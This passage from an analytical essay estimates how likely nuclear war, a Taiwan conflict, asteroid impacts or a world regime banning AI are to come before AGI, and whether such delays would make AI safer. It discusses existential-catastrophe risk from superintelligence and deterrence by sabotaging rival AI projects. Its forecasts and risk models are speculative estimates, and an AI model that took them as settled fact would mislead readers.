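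Governments could probably halt AI development for ten or twenty years mainly by controlling chips, which would not require totalitarian rule. To make the halt permanent, they might eventually have to control ordinary computers and suppress ideas that anyone could write down, which would be much closer to Bostrom's Panopticon.

### The dispute over enforced halts and tyranny

Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir, fears that attempts to prevent catastrophe will lead to a world state. In a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*, he said that people's default answer to existential risks is world government. He argued that, to control AI, such a government would have to record every keystroke on every computer. In lectures in San Francisco that autumn, he described the danger in Christian terms, as an Antichrist who gains power by promising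 to save people from disaster.

The argument does not depend on Thiel's theology, and Caplan made a secular version of it on Econlib (2008). A government that could prevent anyone from training an AI model could use many of the same powers against its critics, and it would not have to use them against the danger that had justified them.

Supporters of a treaty can answer that recording keystrokes is unnecessary as long as training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips. The proposal by Scher and colleagues would let countries keep their own armies, courts and elections, so there would be no world government to capture. Critics could reply that a treaty depends on its members' willingness to stay in it. If one country left and began training larger models, the others might demand an authority powerful enough to stop it, and that authority would be harder to restrain than a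 group of inspectors.

Douthat raised a different objection, that an Antichrist who used fear of technology to control the world might rely on tools that Thiel himself was building. Thiel denied that he was doing this. But Douthat's point holds whatever Thiel intends. The study of Chinese police shows that governments can acquire AI for political control without a world government or a halt to AI development, so refusing to restrict AI does not protect against tyranny.

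Bostrom acknowledges that building a system for "turnkey totalitarianism" is risky even if nobody intends to use it. He suggests requiring several independent parties to approve its use and showing officials only the information they need. These safeguards would reduce the danger only as long as the parties remained independent, and a dictator's first step would be to replace them. Bostrom also argues that a system built carefully in a calm period might be less dangerous than one built in panic after an attack. He presents civilisation's vulnerability as one reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, which people must weigh against the reasons not to have them.

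Controlling a few companies may not always be enough. The philosopher Huemer (2020) argues that technologies that are more powerful for good are usually more powerful for harm too, and that if technology advances far enough, one person will be able to destroy everything cheaply. If that became true of AI, a lasting halt would have to cover everyone. But the argument extrapolates a trend very far. Defences also improve, and no private group is known to have made a nuclear weapon in the eighty years since the first one.

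Nielsen takes the danger seriously but wants to preserve free institutions and most of the benefits of science. He also considers a "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which humanity is extremely unlikely to discover anything that makes its own destruction nearly inevitable, even without much stronger policing. He treats the two hypotheses as ends of a range, and thinks much of the disagreement about how to govern technology comes from where people fall on it. He suggests taxing AI companies for the harm their products cause, so that markets reward work on protective technologies. Such a tax would restrict freedom far less than a worldwide ban, but it would probably also delay AI less, since companies expecting large enough profits could pay it and carry on.

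## How likely each is to come before advanced AI, and how far it moves the forecast

A nuclear war, an asteroid impact or a worldwide ban can prevent an intelligence explosion only if it comes first. The chance of that depends on how often such events happen and how far away AGI is. Current forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by about twenty years, and this difference affects the chance more than most of the uncertainty about the obstacles does.

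### What the forecasts assume

Surveys of AI researchers usually leave catastrophes out of the forecast. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Katja Grace and colleagues kept that condition in later surveys. In one of these, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 2,778 researchers collectively gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Because that forecast assumes no major disruption, a real-world forecast also has to account for the possibility of one.

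Forecasters who extrapolate trends usually assume, without saying so, that no catastrophe will interrupt AI development. METR, for example, measures the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. That trend can continue only if companies keep getting chips and electricity, and extrapolating it doesn't account for the chance that a war disrupts the supply.

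Forecasting sites do not set this condition. In late October 2026, the median forecast from about 1,900 people on Metaculus was that the first general AI system would arrive on 8 November 2030. They gave a 25% chance that it would come before late March 2028 and a 25% chance that it would come after October 2036. To count as general AI, a single system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assemble a complicated model car and do well on tests of knowledge and programming.

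In principle these forecasts already account for catastrophes, but it is hard to tell how fully they do so. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) accepts dates up to the end of 2199, and in February 2025 forecasters put only 1.7% of their probability after that. That 1.7% has to cover everything that could permanently stop AI development, as well as the chance that AGI is too difficult. But forecasters have little reason to think hard about the collapse of civilisation, because nobody would be around to reward them for predicting it correctly.

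Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expect a much longer wait. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert in April and May gave an 80% chance that most of its panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave 2047. To count as AGI under the institute's definition, a commercial system must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

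The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that panelists never agree, or agree only after 2100. Including it moves the median to about 2057, because the experts' overall probability reaches 50% when their conditional probability reaches 62.5%. Some of that 20% may already represent catastrophes, and adjusting the 2057 date for them could count them twice, so the calculations below start from 2050.

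There is some evidence that the experts underestimate the pace of AI progress. They expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed. The Metaculus median, however, is unstable. It was April 2030 in February 2025 and June 2033 at the end of that October (Anthony, 2020). By July 2026 it was October 2032, and by October 2026 it had moved almost two years earlier. No nuclear war or other global catastrophe began or ended in that time, so forecasters were presumably reacting to news about AI.

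A wait of 4 years, from Metaculus, and one of 24 years, from the institute's experts, make a reasonable range.

### Two constant rates

Suppose that an obstacle has a constant chance *h* of happening each year, and that AGI has a constant chance *a* of arriving each year if nothing interrupts the work. In any short period the two chances are in the ratio *h* to *a*, and this ratio never changes. The probability that the obstacle comes first is therefore

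*P* = *h* / (*h* + *a*).

We can find *a* from a forecast's median wait *m*, the time by which there is a 50% chance that AGI has arrived. Then e^(−*am*) = ½, so *a* = ln 2 / *m*, or about 0.693/*m*. A median wait of 4 years gives *a* = 17.3% per year, and a wait of 24 years gives 2.9%.

The estimate above puts the yearly probability of a nuclear war that would set AI back by decades at 0.05% to 0.2%. At 0.2%, the chance that such a war comes before AGI is 0.2 / (0.2 + 17.3), or 1.1%, if the wait for AGI is 4 years, and 6.5% if it is 24. At 0.05%, the chances are 0.3% and 1.7%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use a higher figure, 7% over about twenty years or 0.36% a year, which gives 2% and 11% for the same two waits. They count any nuclear war that would delay AGI past a deadline, including wars that would delay it by only a few years.

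The other two obstacles are much less likely to come first. Excluding asteroids that astronomers have already tracked, the chance of an impact by an asteroid or comet over 1 kilometre across is about 1 in 6 million per year. The chance of such an impact before advanced AI is therefore about 1 in a million for the shorter wait and 1 in 170,000 for the longer one. Using the long-run average of one impact every 640,000 years, which ignores the surveys, raises the chance for the longer wait to only about 1 in 18,000.

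Caplan gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last another thousand, which is about 0.005% a year. If half of such regimes would hold AI back, the rate is 0.0026% a year, and the chances of one coming before advanced AI are about 0.015% and 0.09%. A constant rate probably exaggerates the danger over the next four years, since no government is close to ruling the world, but Caplan's estimate leaves out shorter-lived regimes.

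An obstacle that comes first also changes the median date. Treat it as a permanent stop to begin with. The probability that AGI has arrived by year *t* is then

*a* / (*a* + *h*) × (1 − e^(−(*a* + *h*)*t*)).

The new median is the value of *t* at which this equals one half. For *h* = 0.2% and a 24-year wait, the new median is 24.8 years, so the possibility of war moves the forecast about nine months later. For a 4-year wait, the shift is about a week. With Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' 0.36%, the shift is two weeks for the 4-year wait and about a year and a half for the 24-year wait.

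When *h* is small, the median shifts by roughly 0.64 × *h* × *m*². Doubling the wait therefore quadruples the shift, although it only doubles the chance that war comes first. A longer wait gives war more time to happen. It also spreads AGI's possible arrival over more years, which means a given loss of probability takes longer to make up.

Real forecasts do not follow a constant rate exactly. With a constant rate and a median wait of 4 years, AGI would have a 25% chance of arriving within 1.7 years and a 75% chance within 8. Metaculus forecasters give about 1.4 and 10 years, which is fairly close. The experts' dates are more bunched than a constant rate implies. The chance that a rare obstacle comes first is roughly its yearly rate multiplied by the average wait for AGI. Bunching therefore lowers that chance slightly under the experts' forecast, while the long tail of the Metaculus forecast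 raises it there.

An obstacle could also come between AGI and superintelligence. Metaculus forecasters expect the first superintelligent AI about 28 months after a weaker form of AGI, with quartiles of 8 months and almost 10 years. At 0.2% a year, the chance of nuclear war in that interval is about 0.7%. This adds little to the total risk if AGI is decades away, but if AGI is only four years away, it is more than half as large as the 1.1% risk before AGI.

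### Interruptions that end

Most nuclear wars would not stop AI permanently. Toby Ord estimates a 0.1% chance per century of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war. At that rate, the chance that such a catastrophe permanently stops AI before AGI arrives is about 0.006% with the shorter wait and 0.03% with the longer one.

However, a setback that kept AGI from arriving until 2085, such as a war in 2035 that interrupted AI development for fifty years, would move the forecast median as much as a permanent stop. The length of a long setback affects the average date instead. With a 24-year wait and a 0.2% yearly chance of a war, a fifty-year setback adds 6.5% × 50, or about 3.2 years, to the average, and a two-hundred-year setback adds 13 years. Because unlikely events can change the average a great deal, the median is a better guide to when AGI is likely to come.

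A much shorter interruption can matter more if it is likely enough. In 2021, six superforecasters gave a median 14% chance that a conflict between China and Taiwan would kill at least 100 people within five years, which is about 3% a year. Not every such conflict would disrupt the chip industry, but traders on Manifold have put the risk of an invasion higher than that.

Suppose a war over Taiwan has a 3% chance of happening each year, happens at most once, and delays AGI by three years. This delay is longer than the 1.6 to 2 years calculated above for three years without new chips, because that calculation was probably optimistic. The war would have a 15% chance of coming before AGI if the wait for AGI is 4 years and a 51% chance if it is 24. It would push back the median AGI date by about three and a half months in the first case and 19 months in the second.

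On these figures, a conventional war over Taiwan has a larger effect on the forecast than a nuclear war between the largest powers, though it would do far less damage. But the effect should shrink as companies build advanced plants elsewhere. It is probably too pessimistic to assume that the industry will stay as dependent on Taiwan over 24 years as it is now.

### Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' ten factors

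Few published AGI forecasts explicitly include catastrophes. One that does is by Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, who was an engineer at OpenAI with a good record in forecasting competitions. They wrote it in 2023 for an essay contest run by the foundation Open Philanthropy. They estimated the chance that "transformative AGI" would be in wide use by 2043. By this they meant AI that can do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, at or below the cost of a human worker.

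They listed ten conditions and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had been met. For comparison, they also gave figures for 2100.

| Condition | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans do | 40% | not needed |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 75% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 90% |
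| Chip and power production grows enormously | 46% | 99% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% | 90% |
| Early AGI does not cause or advise a delay | 90% | 95% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 95% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% | 98% |
| All ten together | 0.4% | 41% |

The 70% for war is the chance that war does not derail AGI. It comes from a 40% chance of a severe war by the end of 2042 and a 75% chance that such a war would push AGI past the deadline, which together give a 30% chance of derailment. Most of that 30% comes from the risk of a war over Taiwan. For nuclear war alone, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 7% chance of derailment, based on a 10% chance of a war between great powers and a 70% chance that it would be severe enough to derail AGI. They chose the 10% as a compromise between Metaculus forecasts of 20% to 45% for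 a great-power war or world war and a tournament estimate of 2% for a nuclear war that kills at least a tenth of humanity.

War contributes little to their low total. Without the war factor, the result would rise from 0.4% to just under 0.6%. Without any of the five derailments, it would still be only about 1%, because the probabilities of the five technical conditions multiply to that. The deadline also makes a large difference. For 2100, they raise the chance that war doesn't derail AI development from 70% to 90%, despite the extra years in which a war could happen, because development would have time to recover from one.

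Critics objected that the conditions are not independent. Better algorithms would make AI cheaper to run, help engineers design robots and attract money for chip factories, so meeting one condition makes the others more likely. Treating linked events as independent can make the combined probability far too low. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves give the example of Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming he had to pass six stages with a 50% chance at each. A candidate who had survived five stages would have had much better than even odds at the sixth.

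They replied that they had avoided this mistake by making every probability conditional on the earlier successes. For example, they expected that in a world on its way to AGI, companies would build chip factories much faster and wars would be more likely. This soundly answers the charge that they simply multiplied the odds as if they were unrelated, but their adjustments may still have been too small. One critic pointed out that if chip production had grown enormously by the time of a war, it would no longer be so concentrated in Taiwan. They conceded that their odds for Taiwan might be too high because they had relied on today's distribution of factories.

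A further objection is that the list includes surprises that slow AI down but none that speed it up. An international race, a scientific breakthrough by an expensive early AGI, or a rush of investment could put the world on course for AGI when it otherwise would not be. If each had a 5% chance of doing so, the overall probability would be about 14%, more than thirty times the original result. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that they had not given such events an explicit probability and that including them would be reasonable.

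Events since 2023 favour the critics on this point. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought AI was unlikely to speed up its own development much before transformative AGI, partly because a shortage of money limited research more than a shortage of human brains did. Companies are now spending almost $1 trillion a year on chips and data centres, and METR attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. An international race is also plausible. The median forecast on Metaculus for the start of a Manhattan- or Apollo-style project to build AGI is February 2028, though only 91 people have answered. A low estimate for their exact definition is still defensible, because none of this proves that cheap robots or very low running costs will come by 2043, but 0.4% looks much too low.

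If so, the derailments matter more than they did in the original calculation. If each of the five technical conditions had an 80% chance of being met, together they would have a 33% chance, and the five derailments would reduce this to 12%. Removing war from the list would raise the result to about 18%, a difference of over five percentage points, compared with a fifth of a point in the original calculation.

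But the risk of war before the deadline also falls as time passes. By the end of 2026 there had been no invasion of Taiwan and no use of nuclear weapons, and 16 of the 19 or 20 years remained. At the yearly rate implied by their 40% chance of a severe war, and with a 75% chance that such a war would derail AGI, the chance of derailment by war would now be about 26%. They also advised readers who expect AGI within five or ten years to reduce the derailment figures substantially. Over a four-year wait, the same assumptions give about a 10% chance of a severe war and about a 7% chance of derailment.

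Regulation may be a more serious obstacle than it seemed in 2023. In June 2026 the United States government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. Shortly before that, the median expert surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict a model's initial release on safety grounds. But companies can continue research on a model they are barred from releasing, so such a restriction might delay AGI very little.

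### AI progress as a cause of war

The model above assumes that war is equally likely every year. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished state risks, which accumulate for as long as a situation lasts, from transition risks, which people face once, when they go through a change. Asteroid impacts are a pure state risk. Nuclear war may be partly a transition risk, because the approach of AGI could give governments reasons to fight. In that case, much of the risk of nuclear war would remain even if AGI were only a short time away.

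In *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) bases this argument on the political scientist James Fearon's explanation of why rational states fight. War destroys things both sides value, so there should always be some bargain both would prefer to fighting. Fearon argues that states may fail to reach it mainly because they cannot trust each other to keep it, or because they hide their strength and therefore disagree about who would win.

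Rapid AI progress could worsen both problems. A country about to gain an overwhelming technological lead might promise not to use it against its rivals, but once it had the lead, nobody could punish it for breaking the promise. A rival that foresaw this might attack while it still could. Secret research would also make it harder for governments to judge one another's strength. Cotton-Barratt adds that leaders under stress may misunderstand technologies that change every few months, and that some may hope AI will let them rule without public support and so be less afraid of starting an unpopular war.

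*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes specific weapons that could create such fears. AI might locate the submarines and mobile missile launchers that countries rely on to retaliate after a nuclear attack, or improve missile defences enough to stop the retaliation. Even trying to build such weapons could tempt rivals to act early.

But Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to turn to sabotage before war. They argue that a state seeking sole control of superintelligence would face cyberattacks on its AI projects, or even strikes on its data centres, and that fear of this could deter every state from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and compare it to nuclear deterrence. Successful sabotage would delay AI without a large war. However, governments can detect a missile launch far more easily than a breakthrough inside a laboratory, so they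 might attack a project that was not close to superintelligence or fail to notice one that was. A strike on another country's data centres could also start a large war.

AI might also make war less likely, by improving arms inspections or helping governments negotiate. Cotton-Barratt expects the danger to grow before such tools are good enough for rivals to trust. He adds that a tenfold rise in the risk of nuclear war would be alarming even if a tenfold fall were equally likely. The average of the two is about five times the present risk.

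Suppose that the yearly risk of a nuclear war that causes a setback is normally 0.2% but rises fivefold, to 1%, during the last five years before AGI would arrive. The chance that war comes first is then about 4% with a 4-year wait and 10% with a 24-year wait, instead of 1.1% and 6.5%. If the war stopped progress toward AGI permanently, it would move the median by about 40 days in the first case and two years in the second. The fivefold rise is an illustration, since nobody has measured the effect, but the arguments for some increase are strong enough that a constant rate probably understates the risk.

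Experts also associate faster AI progress with greater danger. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them about AI-related catastrophes that kill over 10% of people within five years. If AI progress is slow, the median expert gives a 0.08% chance of one by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If it is rapid, the chances rise to 1% and 10%, and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 is 15%. These estimates cover more than war, and many of the catastrophes could happen after AGI, when they could no longer delay it.

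### AI progress as a cause of tyranny

The same survey asked how AI might affect democracy. The Economist Intelligence Unit classes two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The median expert expected little change by 2040 overall, but gave about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would become authoritarian if AI progress is rapid. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance could support an "unshakable totalitarian regime".

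These risks concern national governments. A country could become authoritarian and still race its rivals to build AGI, which would, if anything, bring AGI sooner. To delay AGI, a regime would have to control or persuade every other country capable of building it. Even if AI progress made a lasting world regime that bans AI ten times as likely, the chance of one arising before AGI would be only about 0.15% with the shorter wait and 0.9% with the longer one. AI therefore seems much more likely to help a regime last than to help one ban AGI before it exists.

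### Whether survivors see a biased record

People can only study the past from a world in which somebody survived. In a 2010 paper, *Anthropic Shadow*, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that this makes the most destructive events look rarer than they are. Suppose that a certain disaster has a probability *P* of happening in some period, and that if it happens, observers survive with probability *Q*. Among worlds that still contain observers, the share with the disaster in their past is

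*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

If the disaster has a 50% chance of happening and observers have a 10% chance of surviving it, only about 9% of the worlds with observers have it in their records. Someone who estimated the risk from those records would get about 9% instead of 50%.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects this conclusion in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). The dispute is over whether people may count their own survival as evidence. The probability of being alive with no disaster in the record is 1 − *P*, however deadly the disaster would have been, so surviving with a clean record is ordinary evidence that the risk is low. Those who defend the shadow say that survival cannot count, since nobody could have observed anything else. But in an example from the philosopher John Leslie, a prisoner whom a whole firing squad has missed can reasonably suspect that they meant to miss,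 even though he could not have observed his own death. The example supports Thomas, though philosophers still disagree about how far it applies to the survival of a whole species.

The dispute hardly affects the rates used here. Even a full nuclear exchange would very probably leave survivors, and if the chance of that (*Q*) is 99%, a true risk of 50% appears in the record as 49.7%. Counts of asteroids and of craters on the Moon do not depend on anyone having survived an impact. A totalitarian regime would leave many people alive to remember it. Observer bias matters much more for events that would almost certainly kill everyone, and those contribute very little to the chance that something interrupts AI development.

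### Probability, length and effect compared

In the table below, the first figure in each pair is for a median wait of 4 years and the second is for a median wait of 24. The shift in the median is calculated as if every interruption except the war over Taiwan were permanent, so it is an upper limit for impacts that would delay AI by only a few years. All the shifts are small compared with the 20 years between the two forecasts.

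| Obstacle | Chance per year | Chance it comes before AGI | Likely interruption | Shift in the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional war over Taiwan | 3% | 15%; 51% | about 3 years | 3.5 months; 19 months |
| Nuclear war that causes a setback | 0.05% to 0.2% | 0.3% to 1.1%; 1.7% to 6.5% | decades or longer, rarely permanent | 2 to 8 days; 2 to 9 months |
| The same, if AI progress raises the risk | 0.2%, then 1% in the last five years | 4%; 10% | decades or longer, rarely permanent | 40 days; 2 years |
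| Asteroid or comet over 1 km | 1 in 6 million | 1 in 1 million; 1 in 170,000 | several years, longer for the largest | 1 minute; half an hour |
| Lasting world regime that bans AI | 0.0026% | 0.015%; 0.09% | up to a thousand years or more | 2 hours; 3 days |

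## What a delay would do to the danger from AI

An interruption to AI development could make AI safer if researchers used the extra time to learn how to control it. It could also make AI more dangerous if it left behind hostile governments that raced to build it. Waiting would also leave people exposed for longer to other dangers that a well-controlled superintelligence might have removed.

### Risks that grow with waiting

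Bostrom's distinction between state risks and transition risks helps to explain when haste is worthwhile. State risks, such as the risk of an asteroid impact, add up over time, so people can reduce them by leaving the dangerous state sooner, for example by building an asteroid defence.

The risk from creating superintelligence is a transition risk, which Bostrom calls a "step risk". EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* points out that there is no general reason to postpone or hurry such a step. A delay reduces the risk if people use the time well and increases it if they build the system in worse circumstances.

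A superintelligence that did what people wanted could end most state risks by deflecting asteroids, curing new diseases and helping governments avoid war. Each year of delay therefore adds another year of exposure to them. Waiting improves humanity's chances only if it lowers the transition risk by more than it adds in state risk.

### McAleese's calculation

In 2022, McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built that year would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. His figure lies between Ord's estimate of 10% for the century, which assumes that people will work hard on safety first, and the 90% or more that McAleese thought possible if nobody had worked on safety at all.

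He then assumed that safety research would lower the risk by about 1 percentage point a year, so that solving the problem would take about fifty years. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, which slows progress. But their number is growing, and their work becomes more relevant as they learn what kind of system a superintelligence will be. McAleese guessed that these effects would roughly cancel out, so the risk would fall steadily.

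For the other risks he used Ord's figures from *The Precipice*. All natural risks together have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing an existential catastrophe, or 0.0001% a year. A year's delay would therefore remove 10,000 times as much risk from AI as it added from nature. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage each add a risk of 1 in 1,000 per century, and natural pandemics add 1 in 10,000. These bring the total state risk to about 0.003% a year, so a delay of a thousand years would add only about 3%.

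New technologies other than AI matter much more. Ord gives a 1 in 30 chance of an existential catastrophe this century from engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 from unforeseen human-made dangers and 1 in 50 from other human-made dangers. If these are independent, the combined risk is about 8%, or an average of nearly 0.09% a year. The table shows how McAleese's result changes with the assumptions.

| Risks counted | AI risk removed by a year's delay | Other risk added | Ratio |
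|---|---|---|---|
| Natural risks only | 1 point | 0.0001 points | 10,000 to 1 |
| All state risks | 1 point | 0.003 points | 300 to 1 |
| All state risks, with nuclear risk ten times as high | 1 point | 0.012 points | 80 to 1 |
| State risks and new technologies | 1 point | 0.09 points | 11 to 1 |
| The same, with safety progress a tenth as fast | 0.1 points | 0.09 points | about 1 to 1 |
| State risks and new technologies, with nuclear risk at 1% a year | 1 point | 1.1 points | about 1 to 1 |

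The last row uses the 1% figure given above for nuclear war in the final years before AGI, which assumes that AI progress makes such a war five times as likely. Few such wars would be existential catastrophes, so the row is an extreme case.

The ratios somewhat understate the benefit of waiting. Suppose that the risk from AI is *p* and falls by *k* a year, while the other risks amount to *s* a year. Waiting then improves the chance of surviving everything as long as

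*k* > *s*(1 − *p*).

The factor 1 − *p* is included because another catastrophe makes a difference only if AI would otherwise have gone well. When *p* is 50%, a gain of 1 percentage point a year justifies waiting as long as the other risks are below 2% a year. As *p* approaches zero, this limit falls to the 1% that McAleese gives.

The assumption of steady progress matters more. Suppose instead that AI risk falls each year by 2% of its current level, which is 1 percentage point in the first year and less in every later one. If we count only state risks, it would be worth waiting nearly 300 years, until the risk from AI had fallen to about 0.2%. With other risks at 0.09% a year, it would be worth waiting only about 120 years, and people would have to accept an AI risk of about 4%. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a gamble of a few per cent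 could be rational for humanity.

Ord's figures for the other risks may also be too low. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, reports an objection from Kenzi Amodei based on the absence of visible aliens. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but have seen no civilisation spreading among them, so at least one step between a lifeless planet and such a civilisation must be extremely hard. If that step is still ahead, something usually stops civilisations like ours. It is probably not a runaway AI, because an AI that colonised space would be as visible as a civilisation that did. Other dangers would then be greater than they seem, and a delay would expose us to more risk from them.

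But the hard step may already be behind us. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, suggests it may have been the emergence of the first self-replicating molecules or the first complex cells. An AI might also destroy its makers without spreading into space. Amodei's argument is a reason to doubt the figure of 0.003% a year, but it doesn't give us a better estimate.

### What people alive today could lose

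McAleese counts only existential catastrophes, so his calculation leaves out the people who would die of ordinary causes during a delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people who already exist, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence could cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. Building it immediately would then increase average life expectancy unless it had more than a 97% chance of killing everyone (1 − 40/1,400).

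If safety improves with time, a short wait can do better still. Let *p*₀ be the risk at the start, *r* the rate at which it falls, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence, here 1/40 and 1/1,400. The wait that maximises life expectancy is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if the quantity in square brackets is less than 1. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 2% of its level each year, the best wait is zero. On the same assumptions, someone who cared only about humanity's survival would wait a century or more. If the risk fell by 10% a year, the best wait for people alive today would be about nine years, and if it halved every year, about four.

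The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead* that Bostrom's paper *Optimal timing for superintelligence* is an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper expected people to quote it as a general case for speed. Bostrom replied there that he would not defend the paper's viewpoint as correct, but that it might form part of a more plausible view. The paper leaves out future generations, whose existence depends on humanity surviving, so it can't settle how long humanity as a whole should wait.

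People alive today could lose a lot from a catastrophe that set AI back by generations, because they would get none of the medical benefits of superintelligence, even if their descendants eventually built it safely.

### Whether a catastrophe buys useful time

The 1 point a year in McAleese's model comes from safety research, and a catastrophe could delay AI for years without adding any. After a full nuclear exchange, survivors would be growing food and repairing power lines. Many safety researchers work in or near San Francisco and London, which an attacker might well target. Company safety teams, government testing institutes and agreements between developers could also disappear. A fifty-year setback in which research stopped might reduce the danger less than a five-year pause in peacetime.

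How much a delay helps also depends on when it happens. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once AGI exists but before it is widely deployed, because researchers can then test the actual system and use it in their work. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, before the work slows down. He therefore recommends moving quickly to AGI and pausing briefly before full deployment, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A nuclear war or an asteroid impact is unlikely to happen in that short period.

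A conventional war over Taiwan would interrupt safety research much less than a nuclear war. Researchers would still have today's models and most of today's chips, and examining an existing model usually takes less computing power than training a larger one. Of the interruptions considered here, the resulting chip shortage would be the most like a deliberate pause. But whereas a collapse of industry would slow both AI and biotechnology, a chip shortage would do little to slow biotechnology, so the risk from engineered pandemics would keep accumulating during the delay.

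*Superintelligence 27* gives Bostrom's reasons for thinking that a shortage of chips might itself make AI safer. When computing power is plentiful, developers can build powerful systems by brute force without understanding them, and small, careless groups can afford to build them too. A system that began to improve itself would also have more machines to expand into.

This advantage could disappear when production recovered. If researchers kept improving algorithms while companies rebuilt the factories, AI could advance very suddenly once new chips arrived. After a long setback, people might have printed instructions for building a language model decades before they could train one. They could then go from no AI to very capable AI within a few years, without the experience of weaker systems that people are gaining now.

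A disaster might instead teach survivors to be careful with technology. Brian Tomasik, who wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk essay discussed above, mentions the Robbers Cave experiment of 1954, in which two hostile groups of boys at a summer camp began to cooperate when they had to solve a shared problem. Governments founded the United Nations after the Second World War for a similar reason. But Tomasik thinks conflicts more often lead to further conflicts, as the First World War led to the Second.

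The early history of nuclear weapons supports him. In 1946, a year after Hiroshima, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949. The lessons people learned would also depend on the disaster. A nuclear war that began with an AI system's false alarm would be a clear warning about AI, whereas an asteroid impact would probably make people want more technology.

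Deliberate pauses can go wrong too. Bostrom warns that AI work could move to militaries or to the least cooperative countries, that a recession could make people more hostile to one another, and that a temporary ban could become permanent. He sees fewer dangers in a pause by a leading developer that uses part of its lead to take extra precautions, since the pause ends when rivals catch up. Anthropic's decision to postpone its next training run by at least six weeks is a small example. A developer that pauses voluntarily can choose when to pause, keep its safety researchers working and resume when the tests go well.

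### War and the race for AI

Tomasik is mainly concerned with how catastrophes affect relations between countries. He wants to reduce suffering in the far future, and he thinks this requires people with different values to compromise over how they build AGI. He expects governments to control the first AGI projects, because armies would not leave so much power to private companies. A war, or a disaster that led to one, would make those governments more likely to race each other to AGI.

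He bases this on the history of nuclear weapons. During the Second World War, the United States employed over 130,000 people on the Manhattan Project, and Germany began a bomb project but never completed it. The Soviet Union, Britain, France and China built their weapons during the Cold War. Tomasik attributes India's programme to its conflict with China, Pakistan's to its defeat by India in 1971, and Israel's to its wars with its neighbours. He thinks war brings large public investment, creates hostility that prevents cooperation, and makes governments willing to take risks to be first. Bostrom notes that before the first atomic test, some people worried the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which turned out to be physically impossible.

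These cases are good evidence that threatened governments seek powerful weapons, but some have chosen not to. Japan and West Germany lost whole cities in the war and later faced nuclear-armed rivals, yet neither built a bomb, largely because the United States promised to defend them. An alliance or a credible treaty might similarly keep some countries out of a race for AI.

Survivors of a catastrophe might also cooperate less than people do now. Tomasik argues that present society is unusually peaceful and humane by historical standards, and that a society rebuilt after a collapse might not be. Perhaps only fairly open societies can develop advanced technology, in which case the survivors' descendants would have to become peaceful before they could develop it. Tomasik replies that a rebuilding society could instead keep order through authoritarian rule. McAleese adds that poor and desperate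 people would be harder to persuade to delay a technology that might help them.

A short war could make AI arrive sooner. Tomasik thinks a new Cold War would speed up AGI, much as the Space Race expanded scientific education. But extra money would probably matter less than it did in 1942. The whole Manhattan Project cost about $26 billion in 2013 dollars, while companies now spend almost $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres. A wartime government could speed up AI more by merging the leading companies' research teams, giving them most of the country's chips and suspending safety rules than by spending more.

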